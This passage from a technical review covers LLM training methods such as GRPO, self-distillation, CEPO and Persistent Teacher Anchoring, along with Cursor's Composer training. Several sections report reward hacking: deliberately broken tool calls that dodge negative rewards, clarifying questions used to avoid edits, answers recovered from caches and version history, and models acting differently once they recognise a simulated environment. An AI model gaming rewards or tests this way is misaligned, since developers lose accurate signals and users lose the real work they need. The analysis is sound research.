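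The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in the Qwen3 family its lead over GRPO grew with model size. Combining the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped a 0.6B model a lot but slightly lowered the 8B model's score. Cursor can't drop the reward in the same way, because its hints cover only selected turns and don't show whether the finished program works.

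The teacher also needs to change less than the student does. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with a teacher that could change but stayed close to the starting model.

### Hints that the student can't reconstruct

A student may be unable to match a teacher that is given extra information. Suppose half the problems in a dataset come with algebraic solutions and half with geometric ones, and nothing in a problem indicates which. The teacher assigns an algebraic opening a probability of 0.9 when given an algebraic solution and 0.1 when given a geometric one. The student is given only the problem, so the best probability it can assign is 0.5. The forward KL at that token is then 0.37 for every problem, and the student can lower the average only by memorizing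 which problem came with which solution.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this. With $R$ for the hidden information, $X$ for the problem and $Y_t$ for the next token, the loss can't fall below the mutual information

$$I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t}),$$

which measures how much $R$ would help to predict the teacher's next token for someone who already knows the problem and the text so far. At the best achievable point, individual problems still push the student in opposite directions. *DemoPSD* (2026) summarizes the expected result as quick gains early in training, followed by a stage in which the student starts to encode the hidden answers.

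*PAST* (2026) constructs an example in which even a perfect teacher can teach nothing. A student writes ten binary digits at random, and the verifier accepts only ten identical digits, so the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and gives that digit a probability of 1 at every position, so an answer written by the teacher always passes. But the last digit of the student's attempt is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever digits come before it, so the teacher's probabilities average 0.5 for each digit at every position. The student already assigns those probabilities, so training doesn't change it.

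These proofs show that transfer can fail, but the gains from OPSD and SDPO suggest that it often succeeds. Some of the gain may not depend on the hidden answer. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites two comparisons in which students improved even when the teacher had no solution to the specific problem.

The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that extra information is safe when the student can work it out from what it will have at test time, and harmful when the student would have to assume or memorize it. Cursor's example, a reminder of the available tools, passes this test because Composer 2's prompt already includes the specification for tool calls, so the reminder probably adds little. In the notation above, $X$ then determines $R$, and the mutual information is zero. The same is true of a style rule that applies to every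 task. A hint that names the file containing a bug would be riskier, because the student might learn to guess at files instead of searching. Cursor hasn't published how often it used such hints. Some later methods decide for each prompt whether to use self-distillation.

### Rebuilding deleted features

The reward for the whole rollout still needs tasks with reliable checks. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems. GRPO compares rollouts of the same problem, so there is no training signal when they all succeed. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

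One kind of task starts with a working codebase that has many tests. An agent deletes code to remove one feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The policy then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests that covered it serve as the verifier. This gives Cursor a hard task with a known solution without anyone writing new tests.

The deleted code can leave traces, though. In one rollout, the model found a deleted function's signature (its name, inputs and output) in a cache left by a type-checking program. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled code. A feature rebuilt from recovered information can pass the same tests as one rebuilt by reasoning about the program, so both earn the reward. Cursor found these cases with agents that monitor the rollouts.

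A later experiment by Cursor shows how much access to existing answers can affect a score. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repairs, Composer 2.5 scored 74.7% under ordinary conditions and 54.0% when Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% under the same restrictions, and an automated audit found that it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Restricting the internet also blocks legitimate uses such as reading documentation, so the drops may overstate the copying. The drops also don't show that the feature-deletion tasks taught Composer 2.5 to look for answers, though those tasks did reward it when it found them. Separate experiments, described later, test whether such rewards affect a model's wider behaviour.

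### Composer 2's asynchronous training

Cursor has published details of its training system for Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way. Both models start from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code before the reinforcement learning for Composer 2.

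The learner, the sampler, the coding environments and the evaluations run as four separate services, so an outage in one doesn't have to stop the others. The learner needs a single cluster with very fast connections, which is expensive and hard to find. The sampler can run without one, so Cursor's partner Fireworks ran it on clusters in the United States and Europe. During quiet hours, the sampler also ran on chips that normally served Composer 1.5 to users.

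The weights are hard to send over this distance because each update produces about a terabyte of them. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly each update, so the learner sends just the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the transfer usually takes under a minute and that the sampler pauses for about 30 seconds to load it. Half-written rollouts then continue under the new weights, as in PipelineRL. An update takes 5 to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute coding session falls at most about two more versions behind while it runs.

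Composer 2's training adds to the earlier evidence that small arithmetic differences can ruin a run. Like Xiaomi, Cursor has the learner reuse the sampler's choice of sub-networks, except where the learner's own scores make that choice implausible. The forward pass stores many numbers in four bits, which requires a scaling factor. Training diverged when all the tokens in a batch shared one factor, and Cursor fixed this by giving each token its own. Using a faster, approximate division in the same step also made training diverge, after roughly a hundred updates.

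Cursor also left out GRPO's disputed step of dividing advantages by the standard deviation, so that minor differences in behaviour wouldn't dominate groups whose rollouts all solve the task. Composer 2's reward includes small terms for coding style, communication and length, as well as correctness. Suppose four rollouts all solve a task and earn 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, because the last one was slightly too long. With the division, the last rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, the same as if the last one had failed the task. Without it, the last rollout gets only −0.015.

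### Real-time RL

Simulating a user's computer is easier than simulating the user. According to Cassano, the model can also sometimes recognize a simulated environment, and it then behaves differently than it does with real users. Cursor therefore runs a second loop on its live service. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this loop.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. It converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs benchmarks to check for regressions. If there are none, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

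This loop is almost entirely on-policy, unlike the simulated one. Rewards from users are noisy, and each request produces only one rollout, so there is no group to compare it with. Cursor uses very large batches to average out the noise and stays on-policy to avoid adding errors from stale data. As a result, training chips sit idle for long periods while sessions accumulate. The loop also can't create a model from scratch, since users won't work with a bad one. Cassano describes it as a way to improve a model that is already good.

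Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of the updated model. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The test used Composer 1.5, so it doesn't measure how much the loop adds to Composer 2 or 2.5.

The live loop also produced reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those sessions could never earn a negative reward. The discarded sessions didn't change the weights, but real attempts at hard tasks did. Most of them failed, and each failure lowered the probability of attempting the task. Some of that probability would have shifted to the broken call, the one response that training never discouraged.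 The missing data biased the update, as DeepSeek warned that restarting rollouts would. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second case, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower that part. This behavior was harder to spot, because asking the user a question is often the right thing to do. Cursor's monitoring showed a sharp fall in the share of responses with edits, and Cursor changed the reward.

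Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object to a model that avoids the work. This helped with visible behaviour such as refusing to edit, but it would help less with code that looks right and fails months later, since the reward arrives within about an hour of the edit.

### The missing ablations

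Between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, Cursor added the hints, used many more synthetic tasks, made the tasks harder and worked on the model's communication style. It has not published a run that leaves out any one of these changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benchmark gains. It also has not compared a hint with a simple penalty on the faulty turn, which would show whether the model needs the teacher's probabilities or only the location of the mistake.

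Cursor could test the hints on the missing-tool example by training the same checkpoint with and without them, then counting the invalid calls and completed tasks. SDPO's results suggest that the hints would help, but those results come from an 8B model that received feedback on whole attempts. Composer 2.5 is more than a hundred times larger and received hints on single turns.

As of early December 2026, Composer 2.5 has no direct successor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents a larger, more general model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the model's release to 8 July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026). In the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a staff member replied that Composer 2.5 remains supported and that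 Cursor still plans to release new models of its size.

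## Rollouts to Recipes and CEPO: letting the verdict choose the update

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all pass, which is why Cursor made its training tasks harder, or from one whose rollouts all fail. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the sampler writes $G$ rollouts, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts, the chance is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but about 85% at a success rate of 2%.

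These groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. The model got either all eight attempts right or none on 51.4% of the problems. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report GRPO runs on 1.5B and 7B models in which more than 35% of prompts produced no correct rollout.

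DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and generates more until the batch is full, which takes many rollouts. Koyluoglu's alternative sorts prompts by how often the untrained model solved them, then tracks which difficulty levels currently give mixed results and draws prompts from those. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as this method to reach the same accuracy.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection to DAPO. At a 2% success rate, only 13% of failed rollouts share their group of eight with a success. DAPO keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures, so the average penalty on the failed rollouts it keeps is about 7.6 times the average before discarding. A success nearly always has failures in its group, so discarding hardly changes the average advantage of successes. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong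 answers it has seen more than to repeat the right ones. This argument is about averages, though, and within each surviving group the advantages still sum to zero, as they would without discarding.

Both remedies change which prompts the policy trains on, but neither helps it learn from a prompt on which every rollout has failed. Learning from such a prompt requires a different kind of update.

### Four queues

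Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rollouts to Recipes*, choose the update separately for each prompt. Their method, Self-Routing, uses two measurements from a group of eight rollouts. Accuracy is the share that the verifier accepts. Confidence comes from the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over each rollout and rescaled within the batch, with low entropy counting as high confidence. These invented examples show the four queues:

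| Prompt | Correct | Confidence | Queue | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a triangle's area from its three medians | 4 of 8 | Medium | GRPO | Raises the successes and lowers the failures |
| Find the last three digits of $7^{2026}$ | 0 of 8 | Low | Self-distillation | Imitates a solution the model wrote when given the answer |
| What is 15% of 80? | 8 of 8 | High | Regularization | A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference version |
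| A probability puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | 0 of 8 | High | Skip | None |

The boundaries between queues are soft. With $a$ for accuracy, the router first computes three numbers and rescales them to add up to one:

$$l\propto e^{-a^2/(2\times0.18^2)},\quad m\propto e^{-(a-0.5)^2/(2\times0.16^2)},\quad h\propto e^{-(a-1)^2/(2\times0.18^2)}.$$

They measure how far the prompt counts as mostly failed, mixed or mostly solved. Four successes in eight give $m\approx0.96$, and one success gives $l\approx0.92$. Each queue then gets a score:

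$$\begin{aligned}s_{\text{GRPO}}&=m+h(1-\Delta)+l(1-c^-)c, & s_{\text{distil}}&=l(1-c^-),\\ s_{\text{reg}}&=h\,\Delta\,c^+, & s_{\text{skip}}&=l\,c^-c.\end{aligned}$$

Here $c$ is confidence, $\Delta$ compares it with the batch average, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ indicate high and low confidence. The router turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to sample a queue.

These formulas don't quite match the paper's description. If $c^-$ is large when confidence is low, the self-distillation score is highest for confident failures, which the router is supposed to skip. The paper's preliminary experiments use simpler scores that do match the description, with $(1-a)(1-c)$ for hesitant failures and $(1-a)c$ for confident ones. The term $h(1-\Delta)$ also sends many prompts with eight correct rollouts to GRPO, where their advantages are zero.

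In those preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on different halves of the dataset and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. On hesitant failures, self-distillation scored 76.9 and GRPO 71.8. On prompts with mixed results, GRPO scored 76.2 and self-distillation 75.5, so the choice of update mattered much more for these failures. GRPO on the mixed half also beat GRPO on the whole dataset, which scored 73.0. Self-distillation on confident failures did worse than on a random half of the data, possibly because some of those prompts have wrong reference answers, which would train the model to justify errors.

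The self-distillation queue is closer to STaR's rationalization than to Cursor's hints. The model writes each solution once, before training, with the answer in front of it, and the student imitates that text later. Earlier evidence suggested that such answer-guided text harms strong reasoning models, but here it helped. These are averages over six tests, four in mathematics and two in general reasoning:

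| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | Self-distillation alone | Self-Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.1 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 86.6 |

Li and colleagues estimate that Self-Routing needs about 54% as much arithmetic as GRPO alone, because fewer prompts go through the compute-heavy update on all eight rollouts.

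The gains are consistent, but some of the underlying scores look odd. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 66.9% on AIME 2024 but 54.4% on MATH-500, which is much easier. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. The evaluation may have rejected correct answers, perhaps because of their format. If so, part of the improvement could come from better formatting.

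Most of the benefit comes from routing by accuracy. A version that used accuracy alone averaged 79.6 on the four mathematics tests, compared with 80.9 for the full method.

### Does one success change the choice?

A much simpler rule may therefore be enough. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation only when every rollout in a group fails, with the correct solution in the teacher's context. It uses GRPO for all other groups. As the model improves, it uses the teacher less often, without a schedule. With 16 rollouts per prompt, it uses the teacher 18.5% of the time when the success rate is 10%, and 0.3% of the time when the rate is 30%.

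In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead route individual rollouts, with a method called SRPO that sends correct ones to GRPO and failed ones to self-distillation. They found that self-distillation on correct rollouts was harmful, probably because it needlessly pulls one valid solution towards another. In their experiments the hint is a successful rollout from the same group, so a group in which every rollout fails has no hint and still provides no training signal.

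The three methods treat a group of eight rollouts with one success differently. I-SDPO leaves the group to GRPO, which gives the success an advantage seven times as large as each failure's and opposite in sign. SRPO removes the seven failures from that comparison. Self-Routing counts the prompt as mostly failed and may replace the whole group with a prewritten solution, which discards the policy's own successful attempt.

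On four science subjects with Qwen3-8B, I-SDPO averaged 70.3%, compared with 66.0% for SRPO, 65.7% for self-distillation and 56.7% for GRPO. But the SRPO paper had reported 78.9% for SRPO and 75.2% for GRPO on the same subjects and model, using the best checkpoint within ten hours. Its GRPO runs used a learning rate from SDPO's grid search, while the I-SDPO experiments used one rate, five times higher, for every method. I-SDPO's lead may be partly due to weak baselines.

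### CEPO: two teachers and one verdict

In a group with mixed results, GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Contrastive Evidence Policy Optimization (CEPO) keeps the verifier's verdict and uses two teachers to set how much weight it gets at each token.

It builds on RLSD, which *Self-Distilled RLVR* proposes after showing how ordinary self-distillation can go wrong. A model trained that way began to cite a "reference solution" it couldn't see, and its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates. In RLSD, the verifier sets the direction of every update, and the hinted teacher changes only the update's size.

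Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, add a second teacher. Both teachers are the current policy with an answer in its context. One gets the correct answer, and the other gets the final answer of a rollout that the verifier rejected. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ for their probabilities and $A$ for the GRPO advantage, token $y_t$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_t=A\Big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}\big(e^{\text{sign}(A)\Delta_t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{P^+(y_t)}{P^-(y_t)}.$$

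The learner treats $\Delta_t$ as a fixed number. At the start of training, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.5. With a GRPO advantage of +1 for accepted rollouts and −1 for rejected ones, three invented tokens get these values:

| Token | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | In an accepted rollout | In a rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step towards the right answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| A connective such as "so" | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
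| A step towards the wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.75 | −1.25 |

The bracket is always positive, so the teachers can't reverse the verdict. A good step in a failed proof still becomes less likely, but by a smaller amount. The hints can leak less than in ordinary self-distillation because they affect only how strongly the update changes the sampled token's probability, though that strength still depends on the hidden answer.

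The second teacher helps remove differences in style. Showing a model any answer can change how it writes, and RLSD, which compares a hinted model with an unhinted one, counts that change as evidence. In CEPO both models are shown an answer, so much of the change cancels out. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes another method, RLCSD, that contrasts correct and incorrect hints for the same purpose.

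Heakl and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images, for 50 updates on 3,000 geometry problems. These are average accuracies on five other tests of reasoning with images:

| Method | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| OPSD | 35.0 | 56.2 |
| SDPO | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| RLSD | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| CEPO | 43.4 | 60.6 |

The paper reports 40.05 for RLSD at 2B, but the five scores it lists average 40.97. CEPO took about 10% longer to train than GRPO.

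CEPO's learning rate was five times that of every other method, which seriously weakens the comparison because the difference could matter a great deal in a run of 50 updates. CEPO also changes the advantages by at most 25%, and $\lambda$ falls to zero by update 25, so the second half of training is ordinary GRPO.

Other runs give some evidence that the hints matter. The 2B model's score fell to 42.0 when each teacher saw a complete rollout, one accepted and one rejected, and to 40.5 when each saw only the first part of a rollout. If these runs used the same learning rate as CEPO, the learning rate can't explain these differences. But keeping $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout gave only 41.4, so the gain is sensitive to the schedule for $\lambda$. A GRPO run at the higher learning rate would show how much CEPO adds.

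CEPO doesn't help with groups that all pass or all fail, because it multiplies an advantage that is already zero. Developers could combine it with Self-Routing by using CEPO in place of GRPO for the mixed groups, but neither paper tests this.

### Distil first, then use the verifier

A developer can also avoid routing by training the student with the teacher first and the verifier afterwards. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OPDSearch+* with Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The teacher, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with no extra training for the task, scored the student's own rollouts with a forward-KL loss. They then trained the best distilled checkpoint with GRPO, mainly rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference.

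The table gives the percentage of exact matches on three tests whose questions need one fact, four whose questions combine several, and all seven.

| Training | One fact | Several facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B teacher, untrained | 46.8 | 34.7 | 39.8 |
| GRPO alone | 51.4 | 23.1 | 35.2 |
| Distillation alone | 44.3 | 30.8 | 36.6 |
| Both at once | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.6 |
| Imitate the teacher's correct rollouts, then GRPO | 50.5 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
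| Distillation, then GRPO | 52.0 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

This is a comparison that MiMo-V2-Flash's developers, who add the two signals together, didn't publish. Using both at once did no better than distillation alone. I-SDPO offers a simple model of why. Suppose the reward is highest at weights $\theta^*$ and the teacher pulls towards $\theta^*+b$, with equally curved losses around the two points. If the teacher's loss has a constant weight $\lambda$, training settles at

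$$\theta^*+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the student stops halfway between the two, and removing the teacher lets it go the rest of the way. Ye and colleagues tested only that one weight, so a weaker teacher signal might have combined better with the reward.

Self-Routing ends up following a similar order. Self-distillation received more than half of the prompts early in training, GRPO's share peaked in the middle, and regularization dominated at the end. A fixed sequence switches every prompt at the same time, whereas a router can switch easy prompts early and return a prompt to the teacher if the policy starts failing it again. The fixed sequence is simpler and needs no rule for borderline groups. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same model and prompts.

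The student beat its 14B teacher by about four points on average, though it trailed on two of the seven tests, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. With a 7B teacher that scored 30.8%, it reached 42.1%. GRPO alone also beat the 14B teacher on one-fact questions, so the student didn't need distillation to do so. Some of the gain may come from how answers were worded, because GRPO rewarded exact matches and the teacher had never trained for them. A 14B model trained with the same reinforcement learning would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

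Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that distillation leads to a solution "that RL alone cannot reach". In their own runs, distillation helped greatly on questions that combine several facts, where GRPO alone scored 15 points lower. But other reinforcement-learning methods did much better than their GRPO run without a teacher. AutoRefine reached 40.5% and GiGPO 42.1%, both with 3B models. GiGPO's average depends heavily on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so the distilled student's lead is more solid than the two-point gap suggests. Still, beating particular methods doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can't reach the same solution.

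Testing the claim would require checking whether the original model ever produces the solutions that the distilled one finds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may fail all eight training rollouts on a problem it can solve within 256 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 256 attempts include at least one success 99.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning with much larger groups could learn from such a problem without a teacher, but it would need much more compute. The distilled student began reinforcement learning with more varied output than the original model, with an entropy of 1.35 compared with 0.82. That fits the more modest claim that distillation makes good solutions common enough for a small group to find.

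## Persistent Teacher Anchoring: accepting or replacing text while it is written

A teacher can also make good solutions more common by correcting the student while it writes. The student proposes a chunk of text, and the teacher checks all its tokens at once. The teacher keeps everything before the first token it rejects, replaces that token, and discards the rest, which the student wrote to follow the rejected token. The student then continues from the corrected text.

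Correcting a mistake during writing removes it before it affects later text, which scoring a finished rollout can't do. But the student then no longer trains only on its own text. The acceptance rule determines how much of that text is kept.

### The exact rule produces the teacher's text

The procedure comes from speculative decoding, which makes a large model generate text faster. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass. This made an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarization model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its output.

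In this literature's usual notation, $p$ is the large model's probability for a token and $q$ the small model's. Here those are the teacher and the student, so $q$ now belongs to the student. The teacher accepts a proposed token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, 40% of such proposals survive. After a rejection, the replacement comes from the tokens that the student proposes too rarely, in proportion to $\max(0,p-q)$. The total probability of writing token $v$ is then

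$$\min(p,q)+\Big(1-\sum_u\min(p_u,q_u)\Big)\frac{\max(0,p-q)}{\sum_u\max(0,p_u-q_u)}=\min(p,q)+\max(0,p-q)=p.$$

The bracketed term is the probability of rejection. It equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel, and the result is exactly the teacher's probability.

Speculative decoding is designed to provide that guarantee, but it defeats the purpose of on-policy distillation. Even if the student proposed most of the tokens, the text has the same distribution as if the teacher had written all of it, so training on it would bring back exposure bias.

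### Speculative Knowledge Distillation

*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses a looser rule that keeps more of the student's tokens by accepting each with probability $\min(1,\,p/((1-\alpha)q))$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the token above is accepted 80% of the time instead of 40%. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (SKD; Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test, accepting any token among the teacher's $K$ most likely and otherwise drawing a replacement from the teacher's distribution.

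The table applies these rules to an invented four-token vocabulary. It shows how often each token ends up in the text.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything (the student's own text) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SKD with $K=3$ | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |
| Loosened rule with $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Exact rule (the teacher's text) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

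SKD nearly eliminates D, to which the teacher assigns a low probability, but doesn't change the student's tendency to choose A. A larger $K$ makes the text more like the student's own and less like the teacher's. Xu and colleagues used $K=25$ and found that values from 5 to 50 worked better than either extreme.

They also measured the mixed text's perplexity under both models, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. On a translation task, the teacher's perplexity was 46.8 for the student's own text, 10.8 for SKD's text and 1.6 for the reference translations. The student's perplexities, in the same order, were 44, 358 and 5,606. SKD's text was therefore far easier for the teacher to judge than the student's own text, and far more predictable to the student than the references were.

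SKD's advantage over on-policy distillation was larger when the student started out weaker. With a 7B Gemma teacher and a 2B student, SKD scored 29.1% on grade-school mathematics and on-policy distillation scored 25.3%. In translation from Assamese, SKD scored 75.3 for quality and on-policy distillation scored 36.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the poor quality of the student's own samples. When they fine-tuned the student first, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on both tasks.

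In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) later found that SKD did worse than plain on-policy distillation when training Qwen3 students on competition mathematics. SKD averaged 24.4% with a 0.6B student and 39.6% with a 1.7B student, compared with 27.2% and 41.2% for plain on-policy distillation.

One reason may be that SKD hands control back to the student after a single token, which may be too short a correction for a small student to use. In *TISD* (2026), forcing one teacher-preferred token into a rollout raised an 8B model's success rate from 1.7% to 9.9%, but made no difference to a 1.7B model. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher keeps writing until it produces a token that is also among the student's most likely. A 1.7B student trained this way averaged 3.3 points more than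 with on-policy distillation.

More teacher text isn't always better. In a test with very short answers, Wang and colleagues found that peak accuracy rose from 67.0% with no teacher text to 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, then fell to 64.5% when the teacher wrote 31.5%. However, the student with the most teacher text kept more of its peak accuracy by the end of training.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

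All these rules assume that text can be withdrawn. A tool call is written as text, but once it runs, its result becomes part of the rollout. Suppose a question is about Paris, Texas, but the student writes a search for the population of Paris, France. If the search runs as soon as the call is complete, its results may arrive before the teacher finishes checking the call. If the teacher then replaces "France" with "Texas", the rollout will contain a search for one city followed by results for the other. If a call deletes files, correcting its text afterward won't restore them.

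Persistent Teacher Anchoring (PTA) separates accepting text from acting on it. In the version tested in *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song et al., 2026), the student proposes chunks of up to 128 tokens. The teacher keeps each token that is among its three most likely and replaces the first one that isn't with its top choice. The accepted text joins a pending turn, which can't trigger any action yet. When the turn reaches its end marker or the closing tag of a tool call, the system commits the whole turn to the rollout, and only then looks for a valid call and runs it. The system adds the tool's result to the rollout unchecked, since neither model wrote it, and the student continues from there.

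In the four-token example, this rule gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0. It moves the student's 0.20 for D to B, the teacher's most probable token, and leaves A and C unchanged. Park and colleagues show that the distance between the resulting distribution and the student's (half the sum of the absolute differences) always equals the probability of a rejection.

### What the student learns from kept and replaced tokens

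PTA's loss treats kept and replaced tokens the same way. At every committed position that the models wrote, training lowers the student's forward KL to the teacher, computed over the teacher's 256 most likely tokens. The prompt and tool results stay in the context but are excluded from the loss, and discarded text never reaches the learner. The target at each position is the teacher's probabilities, which don't depend on the token placed there. Replacing a token matters because it changes the context for everything after it.

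When reverse KL is estimated from sampled tokens, it does matter whether the student or the teacher wrote each token. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss in a method that can replace a student's whole turn before it runs. Each teacher-written token gets an importance weight of $q/p$, which is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 when the teacher writes A. Removing these weights lowered a 1.7B student's success rate on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, from 27.5% to 21.5%. Switching the whole loss to forward KL gave 23.1%. The weights correct only for who wrote the token, and the earlier context is still a mixture of student and teacher text.

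### PTA's results

Park and colleagues used PTA to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In one setting, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer questions with a search tool, with Qwen3-32B as its teacher. In the other, a 2B vision model learned to zoom in on parts of large images, with a 32B teacher. They compared PTA with ordinary on-policy distillation and with no distillation, and followed each with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The student answered every question four times. The scores are unweighted averages over four search benchmarks and three image benchmarks.

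| Score (%) | Before training | RL alone | On-policy distillation, then RL | PTA, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average answer | 19.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| Search, best of four | 30.8 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Images, average answer | 58.7 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Images, best of four | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 |

PTA had the highest average in every row, but ordinary distillation was a weak baseline. In search, it did no better than skipping distillation, and with images it did clearly worse. PTA beat reinforcement learning alone by only 1.0 point in average answer score in search and 1.7 points with images, and it used an extra stage of training. If every search question counts equally, PTA and reinforcement learning alone tie at 28.95%.

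The largest relative gain was on Musique, whose questions require several linked searches. Answers there averaged 10.9% with PTA, 8.2% with ordinary distillation and 6.4% with reinforcement learning alone. An early bad search should do the most harm on such questions, so the result fits the argument for PTA.

Park and colleagues trained each model once, so their significance tests cover only evaluation noise. They report clear differences from ordinary distillation on Musique, PopQA and HRBench8K, an image benchmark. The HRBench8K result is doubtful because their test assumes 800 questions, but the reported scores all fit 200 questions answered four times each. With 200 questions, the same formula gives a p-value of about 0.18 instead of 0.007.

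### Corrections inside the tool calls

In the most informative ablation, run on the image students before reinforcement learning, the system kept the student's tokens inside tool calls even when the teacher rejected them. The teacher still checked everything, and tool calls still waited for the check. The average score fell from 61.0% to 51.2%, below both ordinary distillation (57.8%) and the untrained student (58.7%).

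These corrections made up only 0.82% of the committed tokens, but 84.7% of the image tool calls contained at least one. A zoom call consists largely of coordinates, and one wrong number can select the wrong part of the picture. Small errors matter less in search queries, and the teacher changed only 8.9% of those queries. Park and colleagues didn't run this ablation in search, where the effect would probably be smaller.

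The result shows that waiting for the check isn't enough if the rejected call runs anyway. Every version of PTA they tested waited, so the result doesn't measure the value of waiting. The argument for checking a call before running it therefore depends on the reasoning in the Paris example.

### The cost of checking during the rollout

Scoring finished rollouts added almost no training time in Ma and colleagues' work, but when a teacher checks text during a rollout, the student cannot continue until the teacher responds. Each of PTA's image rollouts needed 109 of these checks at the start of training and 77 after 150 updates.

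Longer chunks help only up to a point. If the teacher accepts each token with probability $a$ and the student proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time, Leviathan and colleagues' formula for the average number of tokens gained per check is

$$\frac{1-a^{\gamma+1}}{1-a}.$$

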